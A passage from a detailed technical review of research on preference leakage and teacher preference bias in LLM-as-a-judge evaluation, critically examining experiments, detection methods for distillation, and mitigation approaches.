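The evidence is weakest when only a small share of the training examples comes from one generator. If the score is proportional to that share, a 10% share should produce a score of about 2.9% on Arena-Hard and 1.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. If the two judges disagree on 30% of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the standard error of the gap between their win rates is about 1.9 points, so a score of 1.8% would be indistinguishable from zero. The results are a good reason not to assume that a 10% share is safe, but they can't establish that it is harmful.

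The experiment also does not show what happens when a developer adds human-written examples without removing synthetic ones. The total was always 30,000 examples, so a smaller synthetic share also meant fewer synthetic examples. At 50%, the student was trained on 15,000 of them. A developer who adds 30,000 human-written examples to 30,000 synthetic ones has the same share but twice as many synthetic examples. If the effect depends on the number of synthetic examples rather than their share, adding human-written data will not reduce it.

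### Training method

Li and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | What the generator supplied | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | Verdicts on pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
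| In-context learning | Four written answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

For DPO, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data. They then sampled two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and asked GPT-4o and Gemini separately which was better. They instructed each model to solve the problem itself first, and not to let the order or length of the answers affect its verdict. One student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and the other on Gemini's.

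The DPO score is much lower than the SFT score, but the training data and starting models differed as well as the training method. Under SFT, the generator wrote every answer that the student learned to reproduce, so each student had its own set of answers to every prompt. Under DPO, the generator only chose between two answers, so the GPT-4o and Gemini students received the same training example whenever their generators chose the same answer. If the generators agreed on 75% of pairs, for example, the students' training data would differ on only the remaining quarter. The DPO students had also already trained on human-written answers, while the SFT students had not.

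Two experiments could separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. One would apply DPO to pairs in which the generator wrote the preferred answer. The other would apply SFT to answers the generator chose but did not write. Without them, the low score shows only that a generator's verdicts passed on less preference than its text did in this setup. It does not show that leakage would be low if DPO were applied to text the generator wrote.

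In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggested that DPO's focus on preferences limits the unintended transfer of a judge's biases. In the final version, they instead cite *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) and say it shows that pairwise training lowers the risk of a model memorizing its training data. That study only partly supports the claim.

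Pappu and colleagues counted a training example as memorized if a model reproduced it almost exactly and a control model that had not been trained on it did not. They tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO that also learns directly from preference data. On one dataset of Python code, two models trained with IPO memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of examples, close to the 17.6% that a different model memorized after ordinary fine-tuning. On a second dataset, which tested whether models reproduced particular file paths, the IPO models memorized 0.6%, compared with 50% for fine-tuning.

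Their main conclusion was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference data to train a separate reward model, is preferable to direct preference learning for sensitive data. With RLHF, the rates were 0.9% and zero. Their study also measured near-exact copying, but a student can learn its teacher's style without copying any particular answer. A simpler explanation for the low DPO score is that a verdict contains little information, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

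The DPO score may still be more than noise. The DPO students scored 7.7% on Arena-Hard, where a score of 7.4% was significant at the 1% level in the main experiment's bootstrap test. Their 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 is less convincing. The strength of the effect may also depend on DPO's drift limit $\beta$, which Li and colleagues do not report.

For in-context learning, the prompt contained four of a generator's answers as examples. The score was slightly negative, so on average each judge was slightly less favourable than the other judge to the model that had seen that judge's answers. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of leakage to the fact that the model wasn't trained on the answers. But four examples are far fewer than 30,000, and a larger model with a longer prompt might imitate the generator's style more closely.

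### Student size

To study the effect of size, Li and colleagues trained students from three model families on data from GPT-4o and Gemini and used the same two models as judges. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Student | Average | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-1B | 26.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 24.5% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 23.4% | 30.9% | 15.8% |
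| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 31.1% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 30.6% | 38.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 35.4% | 50.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.2% | 32.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 27.9% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 31.8% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 30.2% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 24.1% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 25.7% | 33.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 25.6% | 31.7% | 19.4% |

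Smaller students mostly have higher scores. Of the ten steps up in size within a model family, the average score falls in seven and rises in three. The largest rise, from Qwen-2.5-1.5B to Qwen-2.5-3B, comes entirely from the 3B model's Arena-Hard score of 50.7%. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score is lower than the 1.5B model's.

The differences are modest given the range of sizes. Qwen-2.5-14B has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5-0.5B, but its average is only 3.2 points lower. The gap between the smallest and largest student is 3.4 points for LLaMA-3 and 6.2 for Qwen-3. Ties on Arena-Hard do not seem to explain the trend, because the smallest student in each family also scores higher than the largest on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no ties.

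In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues claimed the opposite, that larger students cause more bias. They based this on a comparison of Mistral-7B with Qwen-2.5-14B, which differ in family as well as size. The later results suggest that family mattered more, since Qwen-2.5-7B scores almost the same as the 14B model and clearly higher than Mistral-7B's 23.6%.

Their explanation changed along with the finding. At first they proposed that larger students are better at learning and memorizing the preferences hidden in synthetic data. In the final version, they suggest that small students may only be able to learn features that recur throughout the data, such as its format, and so depend more on the features that a related judge rewards.

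The new explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not measure which features students of different sizes had learned. One test would be to put small and large students' answers in the same format and judge them again. If the explanation is right, the small students' scores should fall further. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the modest decline continues in much larger models.

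### Question type

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sort the questions in both benchmarks into seven types and calculated a leakage score for each.

| Question type | PLS |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Other | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

The low score for mathematics makes sense because a competent judge has a strong reason to choose the correct answer, whatever its style, when only one of the two is correct. If both are right or both are wrong, style can still decide the comparison, which may be why the score is not zero.

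Li and colleagues conclude that subjective questions produce more leakage than objective ones, and they count programming as subjective because a task can have more than one good solution. However, the last sentence of their discussion attributes the stronger effect to "objective questions and dimensions". This contradicts their data and the sentences before it, so they presumably meant "subjective". The phrase also appears in the first version of the paper.

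Programming is not a clear example of a subjective task, because running the code can often show whether it works. But a judge that only reads the code may miss a fault and then give more weight to comments, layout and explanation. Ties could also have raised the programming score, as they did for Arena-Hard as a whole, if most of the programming questions came from that benchmark. Li and colleagues do not say how many questions of each type came from each benchmark, which also makes it hard to tell how reliable the individual scores are.

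They then used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the judges gave for their verdicts. The scores for these dimensions ranged only from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness and responsibility. Factuality (29.2%) and logical coherence (30.2%) both scored higher than clarity and richness, which seem more a matter of taste, so the order does not fit well with the contrast between objective and subjective that Li and colleagues again draw here.

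The method may have produced the narrow range. A judge can give several reasons for one verdict, so the same verdict can count towards several dimensions, which makes their scores more similar. The stated reasons also may not be what decided the verdict. A judge that prefers an answer for its familiar style may still cite its accuracy, so a high score for factuality does not mean that the judge's assessment of the facts was biased.

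## Whether the effect can be detected

The simplest way to look for preference leakage would be to ask the judge which answers came from its student. If the judge favours those answers because it recognizes them, it should be able to identify them. Li and colleagues tested this with the three judges from their main experiment.

### The recognition test

In one version of the test, a judge received a question and a single answer, and predicted whether the answer came from its student, a model trained on data the judge had produced. In the other, it received two answers and had to pick the student's. The table gives the share of correct responses.

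| Judge | Pairs of answers | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 44.2% | 53.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 29.8% | 41.8% |

When a judge had to pick its own student's answer from a pair, guessing would be right half the time, and only GPT-4o did better, by two percentage points. When a judge saw a single answer and had to say whether its student wrote it, the baseline depends on how many of the answers came from that student, which Li and colleagues do not report. If a third of them did, a judge could have scored 67% by always answering no.

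BERT, a much smaller language model often used to sort texts into categories, did far better. The researchers trained it on 80% of the three student models' answers, then had it identify which student model wrote each remaining answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found an even clearer trace with other teachers. They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had replaced much of the base models' distinctive styles with ChatGPT's.

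The students' answers therefore carry a trace of their teacher that shifts a judge's verdicts, even though the judge cannot identify its student's answers when asked. Gemini is the clearest case. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it preferred its own Mistral student in 63% of comparisons with GPT-4o's student and 77% of comparisons with LLaMA's. If it had always labelled the answer it preferred as its student's, it would have been right in about 70% of such pairs, but it scored 44.2% on the recognition test. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues do not say which students and questions they used for that test.

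LLaMA's 29.8% accuracy needs an explanation other than guessing, because reversing its choices would make it right about 70% of the time. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to identify the text they judge to be better as their own. They showed models pairs of answers and asked them, in separate prompts with nearly identical wording, to pick their own answer and to pick the better one. The models that most often picked their own answer in one task also did so in the other, with an $R^2$ of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the type of text. When the other answer came from a stronger writer, models recognized their own less often than chance.

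Attributing the better answer to its own student could explain part of LLaMA's result. On AlpacaEval 2.0, LLaMA gave its own Mistral student only about 40% of the wins against either rival, so this habit would have put its recognition score near 40%. It cannot explain Gemini's score, since Gemini rated its own student's answers highest.

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is harder for judges to detect than self-preference, because earlier research had found that judges could recognize their own text. Later evidence weakens this contrast. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to identify which of the ten had written each text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. For the 500-word texts, 97.7% of their responses named a GPT or Claude model, although models from those families had written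 only 40% of the texts.

All eight recent models that Ansari and colleagues tested as judges favoured their own answers. Judges seem able to favour their own text even when they can't identify it, so a judge's failure to pass a recognition test doesn't distinguish preference leakage from self-preference.

If recognition does occur, it may still add to a judge's bias. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognize their own text, the models also became more likely to prefer it, by a median of 25 percentage points in paired comparisons.

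A judge may also have information that its stated answer leaves out. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, clearly separated its own news summaries from human ones. Telling two models' students apart is harder, but a classifier trained on a judge's activations could show whether they distinguish the students even when the judge's answers don't.

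### Removing style, format and wording

To find out which features of an answer the judges respond to, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging. They ran three versions, meant to remove style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), format, or wording (such as the choice of synonyms) while keeping the content. The table gives the preference leakage score for each pair of judges.

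| Answers shown to the judges | GPT and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

The score for GPT and Gemini fell by 36% to 49%, depending on the version. For LLaMA and Gemini, removing style or format lowered the score by less than a quarter, and removing wording made almost no difference. The score for GPT and LLaMA was close to zero from the start.

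Li and colleagues conclude that style and format matter most and wording contributes little. That fits the LLaMA and Gemini pair better than the GPT and Gemini pair, where removing wording cut the score by more than a third. The data cannot support their suggestion that GPT judges respond more to style and LLaMA judges more to format, because each score combines two judges. For the LLaMA and Gemini pair, the results without style and without format are also nearly the same, at 14.6% and 14.5%.

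The larger problem is that one model, Qwen-3-8B, did all the rewriting. It would have replaced some of the teacher's style with its own, whichever feature it was told to remove. This could be why three different instructions had such similar effects on the GPT and Gemini score. Rewriting may also have introduced errors or blurred real differences in quality, which would have made the verdicts noisier and lowered the score. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without targeting any feature would be a useful control. Repeating the test with other rewriting models would also help.

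Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The original scores are close to those for AlpacaEval 2.0 in the main experiment. If the researchers used that benchmark, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, as estimated above, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. The 8.5-point drop for GPT and Gemini without style is well beyond that, but the drops of about four points for LLaMA and Gemini are not.

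After rewriting to remove style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini was still 9.0%. The rewriting may have been incomplete, or the judges may also respond to an answer's content. Sun and colleagues found that a model's text can be recognized by more than its phrasing. They had another model paraphrase answers from five chat models, then trained a classifier on the paraphrases. It identified the original source 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% with one-paragraph summaries, compared with 20% for guessing.

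Models evidently differ in which points they include and how much detail they give. A rewrite that preserves the content also keeps these differences, which limits how well paraphrasing works as a countermeasure.

The original scores raise a separate question about judges from the same model family. In this experiment, Gemini-2.0 replaced Gemini-1.5 as a judge and produced a score of 17.5% with GPT. Gemini-1.5 had produced 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. If the students were still the ones trained on Gemini-1.5's answers, a later model from the same family produced almost as high a score. But in the earlier experiment on relatedness, replacing both judges with other models from their families lowered the score to 7.6%.

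### Why contamination checks miss it

Benchmark contamination is easier to investigate than preference leakage because it leaves test material in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four ways to look for it: text overlap, membership inference, planted strings and questions written after the model's training.

An overlap check searches the training corpus for long runs of words that also occur in the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that rephrased questions often get past such filters. A perfect check would catch them, but it would still miss preference leakage, because the judge could have written every answer in a corpus that contains no test questions in any form.

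Memorization tests work without access to the training corpus. One such test, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour, often the probabilities it assigns to a text, to estimate whether it was trained on that text. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) tested a membership inference method on StarCoder, a code model whose training data was known to include 108 problems from a programming benchmark. The method flagged 65% to 69% of them. Between 59% and 64% of all the items it flagged were known leaks, though some of the others may have been undiscovered leaks.

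Random strings that a benchmark's creators plant in their test files offer more direct evidence, because a model that can complete one was probably trained on those files. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) examined another sign of memorization, whether a model still answers a multiple-choice question correctly when given only part of it.

These tests also have weaknesses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can erase the probability signals that some of them depend on. A method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) gave scores near 100% to datasets used in training, but scores of up to 60% to some that were only similar. Even a more accurate memorization test would not help against preference leakage, because it should find nothing if the student never saw the benchmark.

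The last method is to write new questions. A contaminated model does worse on them because it can't answer them from memory, and the drop reveals the contamination. Preference leakage wouldn't cause such a drop, because the related judge rewards the way the student writes, which stays the same from one question to the next. The student's scores on old and new questions would be similarly inflated.

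A second judge could reveal the inflation, but a gap between the two judges' scores does not show which judge is wrong. To work that out, an evaluator needs to know which model taught the student. Li and colleagues found that few teacher-student pairs are publicly documented and that most leaderboards do not record them.

### Identifying the teacher

When developers do not disclose a model's teacher, researchers can try to infer it. Li and colleagues suggest that detecting whether models are related could help correct biased verdicts. But identifying the teacher would not by itself establish bias. GPT-4o and LLaMA produced scores near zero when they judged each other's students, so a judge can be a student's teacher without clearly inflating its score.

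In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which model had taught another from the grammar of the student's writing. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on the outputs of five larger models, the teachers. The researchers replaced the words in the texts with their parts of speech, so that "the old house in" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They took the 50 most common patterns of four parts of speech from the teachers' outputs and trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from the patterns a text contained. They then applied the classifier to the students' texts.

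Across seven datasets of summaries, question answering and general instructions, the classifier used grammar to pick the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Using runs of one to four words instead was less accurate on six of the datasets. On the seventh, general instructions, words scored 56% and grammar 55%. That dataset is the closest of the seven to the open-ended benchmarks that preference leakage affects.

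More obvious methods of identifying a student's teacher failed. Comparing the overall similarity between the student's text and each teacher's was barely better than guessing. Comparing the probability that each teacher assigned to the student's text was no more reliable, and Gemma assigned much lower probability to summaries by its own student than to those by other students. This complicates the idea, suggested by *Who Judges Matters*, that judges favour text to which they assign high probability. However, GPT-2 writes poorly, and a more capable student might match its teacher more closely.

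This method can flag a biased evaluation only if the true teacher is among the candidates, because the classifier always picks one of them. Each student also had only one teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues note that further training or a mixture of teachers could obscure the pattern.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, obtained much higher accuracy by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Their method is a form of membership inference, but it looks for traces of a teacher's writing instead of test questions. Each candidate teacher first answers a set of public prompts. For an answer $y_k$ from candidate $k$, let $\ell_S(y_k)$ be the average negative log-probability per token under the student, and $\ell_R(y_k)$ the same quantity under the earlier version, called the reference. The candidate's score is

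$$f_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k),$$

which is high if the student finds the answer more probable than the reference did. The method averages $f_k$ over the prompts and names the candidate with the highest average. It also checks which candidate usually comes out ahead when the individual scores are ranked.

The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Using the student's probabilities alone, the method identified the teacher of only two of 19 students that the researchers had trained. With the subtraction, it picked the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have been trained on R1's outputs.

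In one test, the method identified the correct teacher after the student had trained on only 32 examples. This fits Li and colleagues' finding of no clear threshold below which preference leakage disappears. However, a trace detectable in a model's probabilities may be far too weak to change a judge's verdict.

An investigator usually doesn't know whether the true teacher is among the candidates. For this harder problem, Rawat and colleagues measured the top candidate's lead over the second and reported distillation if it exceeded a threshold. They tested each student once with its teacher on the list and once without, so guessing would be right half the time.

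| Students tested | Models used to set the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Released models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Other students of DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9% |
| The researchers' own students | Other students, including some with the same teacher | 82.9% |
| The researchers' own students | Only students of other teachers | 60.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to an unknown teacher, and its accuracy is only modestly better than guessing. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the three teachers in the researchers' own experiments, was especially hard to detect. A stricter version of the test, which also required statistical significance and agreement between two sets of prompts, flagged only one of Llama's seven students. The other two teachers were reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, and the test flagged all 12 of their students. When the researchers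 removed the reasoning from R1's outputs, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven released models.

The method's reliance on reasoning traces seriously limits its use for preference leakage. All three original teachers in Li and colleagues' main experiment, including Llama-3.3-70B, wrote ordinary answers, and many closed reasoning models hide their full reasoning. The method also requires token probabilities from both the student and a suitable reference model, which many commercial services do not provide. Its developers validated it only on students with one main teacher in the final stage of training. Where those conditions hold, an evaluator could use it to check whether the planned judge had taught the student. Measuring any score inflation would still require verdicts from people or unrelated judges.

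Some methods trace the teacher's influence within a single answer. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original, undistilled student assign to each sentence a distilled model writes. If the teacher assigns a sentence a much higher probability than the original student does, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher. An evaluator who knows which model was the teacher could use this to test whether a judge gives higher scores to answers with more sentences attributed to it.

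### Measuring the degree of distillation

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how heavily a model had been distilled, using two kinds of evidence. The first was models' mistakes about their own identity. The researchers asked models questions such as which company had developed them, using prompts designed to get past their usual responses, and had GPT-4o-mini flag answers that contradicted the facts. For instance, a model that wrongly claimed to be Claude might have been trained on Claude's outputs.

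The researchers checked samples of these labels by hand for four models. Under a strict definition that counted only false claims to be another known model or company, they agreed with 96% to 100% of the flagged cases and 91% to 98% of the unflagged ones. This shows that GPT-4o-mini could detect when a model misidentified itself, but it doesn't show that such mistakes are a sign of distillation. Web pages contain plenty of chatbot text, so a model can pick up another's name without deliberate distillation.

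Developers can also remove the evidence. The base version of Qwen-2.5-72B made strict identity mistakes in 21.1% of attempts, while the instruction-tuned version made none. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained heavily on GPT data but did not have the highest rate. Lee and colleagues suspect its developers curated the data about its identity.

For the second measure, a language model rated how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, Phi-4 4.05 and Llama-3.1-70B 3.63. Nobody knew the true degree of distillation, so the measure's accuracy could not be calculated. High scores could also come from shared training data or from good answers naturally resembling one another.

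To check the similarity measure, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on the evaluation data for three rounds. Its similarity score on Arena-Hard questions rose from 3.55 after the first round to 4.22 after the third, so the measure responds to imitation. However, a student model tested on its own training examples can score highly by memorizing them.

More similarity may not mean more leakage. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a student with 32 billion parameters was more similar to its teacher than one with 1.5 billion (3.77 against 3.25). In Li and colleagues' experiments, smaller students mostly had higher leakage scores. The two results do not directly conflict, because they come from different teachers and students, but they are a reason not to treat similarity as a measure of bias. Researchers would first need to establish how much a given degree of similarity inflates a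 particular judge's scores.

### Auditing dependence through shared errors

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* instead examines the mistakes that two models share. Independent models will often agree on correct answers, but they should rarely fail together on easy questions. This approach needs neither a list of teachers nor access to a model's probabilities.

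The first of its two measures is the behavioral entanglement index (BEI). For question $t$, let $Y_{i,t}$ be 1 if model $i$ answers incorrectly and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the model's estimated probability of failing a question of that difficulty, and $a_t$ the share of the other models that answer it correctly. For models $i$ and $j$ and $T$ questions,

$$\text{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^{\,w}\,\big(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big).$$

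The term in brackets is the observed joint failure rate minus the rate expected by chance. If two models each fail 10% of easy questions, they should both fail on about 1% by chance, so a joint failure rate of 5% would be four points above chance. The exponent $w$ gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

The second measure, cumulative information gain (CIG), uses multiple-choice questions that both models get wrong. It measures how much more often they choose the same wrong option than the option's general appeal would explain.

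The researchers calculated both measures for 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 different questions, in law and business, and calculated the proportion of accepted answers that were correct. This proportion tended to be lower than the judge's overall figure for models that shared more errors with the judge. The rank correlation was 0.508 for BEI and 0.520 for CIG, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match in ranking. When the judges assessed answers to mathematics problems instead, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

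These are moderate associations across models, not rates of correct detection. The BEI result for mathematics also depends on $w$. It was 0.441 with $w = 1$, but 0.032 with $w = 0$ and 0.275 with $w = 2$.

The measure of bias also depends on how accurate the models are. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 93% of its accepted answers will be correct. If it is right only half the time, the figure drops to 76%, so the judge would appear to favour the weaker model. Some of the reported association could therefore reflect differences in the models' ability.

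The audit also cannot show why two models share errors. They might have been trained on the same web pages, come from the same family, or learned from the same teacher. The audit relies on questions with known answers, whereas preference leakage mainly affects open-ended ones. Before evaluators could use shared errors to flag a biased comparison, researchers would need to test the measures on students with known teachers. They would also need to check whether the measures predict how much a related judge's verdicts on open-ended answers differ from people's.

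## Judges trained on another model's verdicts

Most of the judges discussed so far were large general-purpose models. Some evaluators instead train a small open model to judge, because it costs less and they can inspect and control it. The training examples often come from a stronger model, which compares two answers, explains its reasoning and picks a winner. The small model learns to reproduce the explanation and the verdict. The stronger model may also have written the training data for a model that the judge scores.

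Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether such a judge learns to favour its teacher's answers. They called this teacher preference bias, and defined it as

$$P(\text{judge picks the teacher's answer}) \gg P(\text{the teacher's answer is better}).$$

Researchers traced the bias in these judges to the teacher model's preference for its own answers. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts in several widely used training sets for judges, and many of the pairs it compared included one of its own answers. If GPT-4 favoured those answers, a judge trained on its verdicts could learn to favour them too.

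### The test with two teachers

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as a judge on two existing sets of GPT-4 verdicts: AutoJ-pairwise, which had 3,400 comparisons before they removed ties, and a random sample of 2,000 from Preference Collection. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same pairs and trained more Mistral judges on its verdicts and explanations. The judges they compared shared a base model and were trained on the same questions and answers, so only the teacher model differed.

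GPT-4's answers are often better than the answers they are compared with, so a judge that prefers them may be right. Liu and colleagues therefore needed pairs in which GPT-4's answer was worse. They took these from a dataset that Park, Jwa and colleagues built in *OffsetBias* (2024) to expose judges that reward polish over substance.

Park and colleagues produced the bad answers in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a question similar to the original and answered that instead, which gave a detailed reply to the wrong request. The good answer came from GPT-3.5-Turbo or an existing dataset. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original question but deliberately included a fault, such as a false statement or a missing part. Liu and colleagues used the items whose bad answers came from GPT-4.

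The table gives the share of these items on which each judge picked the better answer. In the "same verdict" rows, the training set contained only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner.

| Training set | Items kept | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | Same verdict | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |
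| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection | Same verdict | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 |

The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was less accurate in all four comparisons. If the test had 1,000 items, as Liu and colleagues' ordinary benchmarks did, each gap has a standard error of about two points, so none of the four is likely to be due to chance. But the table has only one trained judge per cell, so we can't tell from it how much a second training run would change the result.

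All the scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Park and colleagues discarded every item that two other judges both got right. Only the differences between judges are therefore informative. A score of 18.2% does not mean that the judge would pick a bad GPT-4 answer four times out of five in ordinary use.

These differences could have more than one cause. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the good answers, so a judge that favoured GPT-3.5 would score higher on this test, and the gap would combine two biases, as the preference leakage score does. The original Mistral model's score of 32.2%, before any training as a judge, helps to separate them. Training on GPT-4's AutoJ verdicts lowered this score by 14 points, and training on GPT-3.5's lowered it by about five. The gap therefore exists mainly because the GPT-4-trained judge became less accurate.

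It is harder to rule out that this judge had learned to prefer long, detailed answers from any strong model. *OffsetBias* contains 1,044 flawed answers by Claude 3 Opus that could have served as a control. If the GPT-4-trained judge had done just as badly on those, its bias would be towards a writing style that several models share rather than towards GPT-4 in particular.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the bias

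With AutoJ-pairwise as the training set, the GPT-4-trained judge was more accurate than the GPT-3.5-trained judge on five of six ordinary benchmarks. The exception was Preference-Bench, where the GPT-4-trained judge scored 72.1% and the GPT-3.5-trained judge scored 87.4%.

Liu and colleagues credit this to GPT-4's close agreement with human preferences. The bias itself may also have helped, because many benchmarks compare a GPT-4 answer with one from a weaker model. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 63 of 100 pairs. An even-handed judge that is right 70% of the time judges 70 pairs correctly. A judge biased toward GPT-4 might be right in 80% of the pairs where GPT-4's answer is better and only 55% of those where it is worse. That judge gets about 71 pairs right, so it appears slightly more accurate.

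A second test compared the judges with people on MT-Bench pairs that contained one GPT-4 answer. People preferred the GPT-4 answer in 62.8% of pairs, the GPT-3.5-trained judge in 66.5%, and the GPT-4-trained judge in 75.3%. The human figure may be too low for a fair comparison, because Liu and colleagues counted ties as GPT-4 losses and had removed ties from the judges' training data. This does not affect the difference of almost nine points between the two judges. That difference is close to the gap on *OffsetBias*, and none of the answers in this test had been deliberately made worse.

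### Bias in the explanations

A judge could learn the bias from its teacher's verdicts, from the explanations or from both. In the "same verdict" runs, both teachers chose the same winner for every training pair, so only the explanations differed. A clear gap remained with both training sets, so GPT-4's explanations must have contributed to it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts also contribute, because the gap was smaller after filtering. It fell from 8.7 to 5.0 points with AutoJ-pairwise but rose from 6.1 to 7.3 with Preference Collection, and changes of this size could be chance. Even with AutoJ-pairwise, the gap narrowed because the GPT-3.5-trained judge got worse, while the GPT-4-trained judge barely changed, from 18.2% to 18.0%. The evidence for bias in the explanations is therefore considerably stronger than for bias in the verdicts.

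Explanations can matter this much because the judge writes one before it gives its verdict. It learns which qualities to look for and bases its verdict on what it finds. In one training example, GPT-4 praised an answer for its richness and depth of analysis, and for its citations, although the answer named no source. A trained judge reasoned similarly on a test item that asked for two persuasive essay topics. One answer gave two topics, while the other proposed two themes for a classroom debate, with arguments for and against each. The judge chose the debate themes for their detail and vivid language, and even said that they followed the request more closely.

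Park and colleagues suspected a similar problem in 2024, but they blamed the answers in the training sets. GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers, so a judge could learn to associate GPT-4's style with winning, regardless of who gave the verdicts. When they trained a judge on additional examples in which GPT-4's answer usually lost, the judge's accuracy on their own test of six biases rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. They warned that such data could create the opposite bias.

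### The three-stage repair

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, AGDe-Judge, which cleans the training data with the help of a second model, the assistant. They tried GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as assistants.

The first stage removes doubtful verdicts. The assistant judges every training pair, and Liu and colleagues use the pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4 to train an auxiliary Llama-2-7B model with DPO. For each pair, they then calculate $\Delta$, a quantity from the DPO loss that measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much this training raised the probability of the labelled winner relative to the loser. A large value suggests a clear difference in quality, and a small or negative one suggests a doubtful label. They keep pairs with $\Delta$ above 5, for which training multiplied the winner's probability relative to the loser's by more than $e^5$, or about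 148.

In the second stage, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers without saying which is better. It then combines those flaws with GPT-4's explanation in a new evaluation that ends with a verdict. In the third stage, Mistral trains on the revised data.

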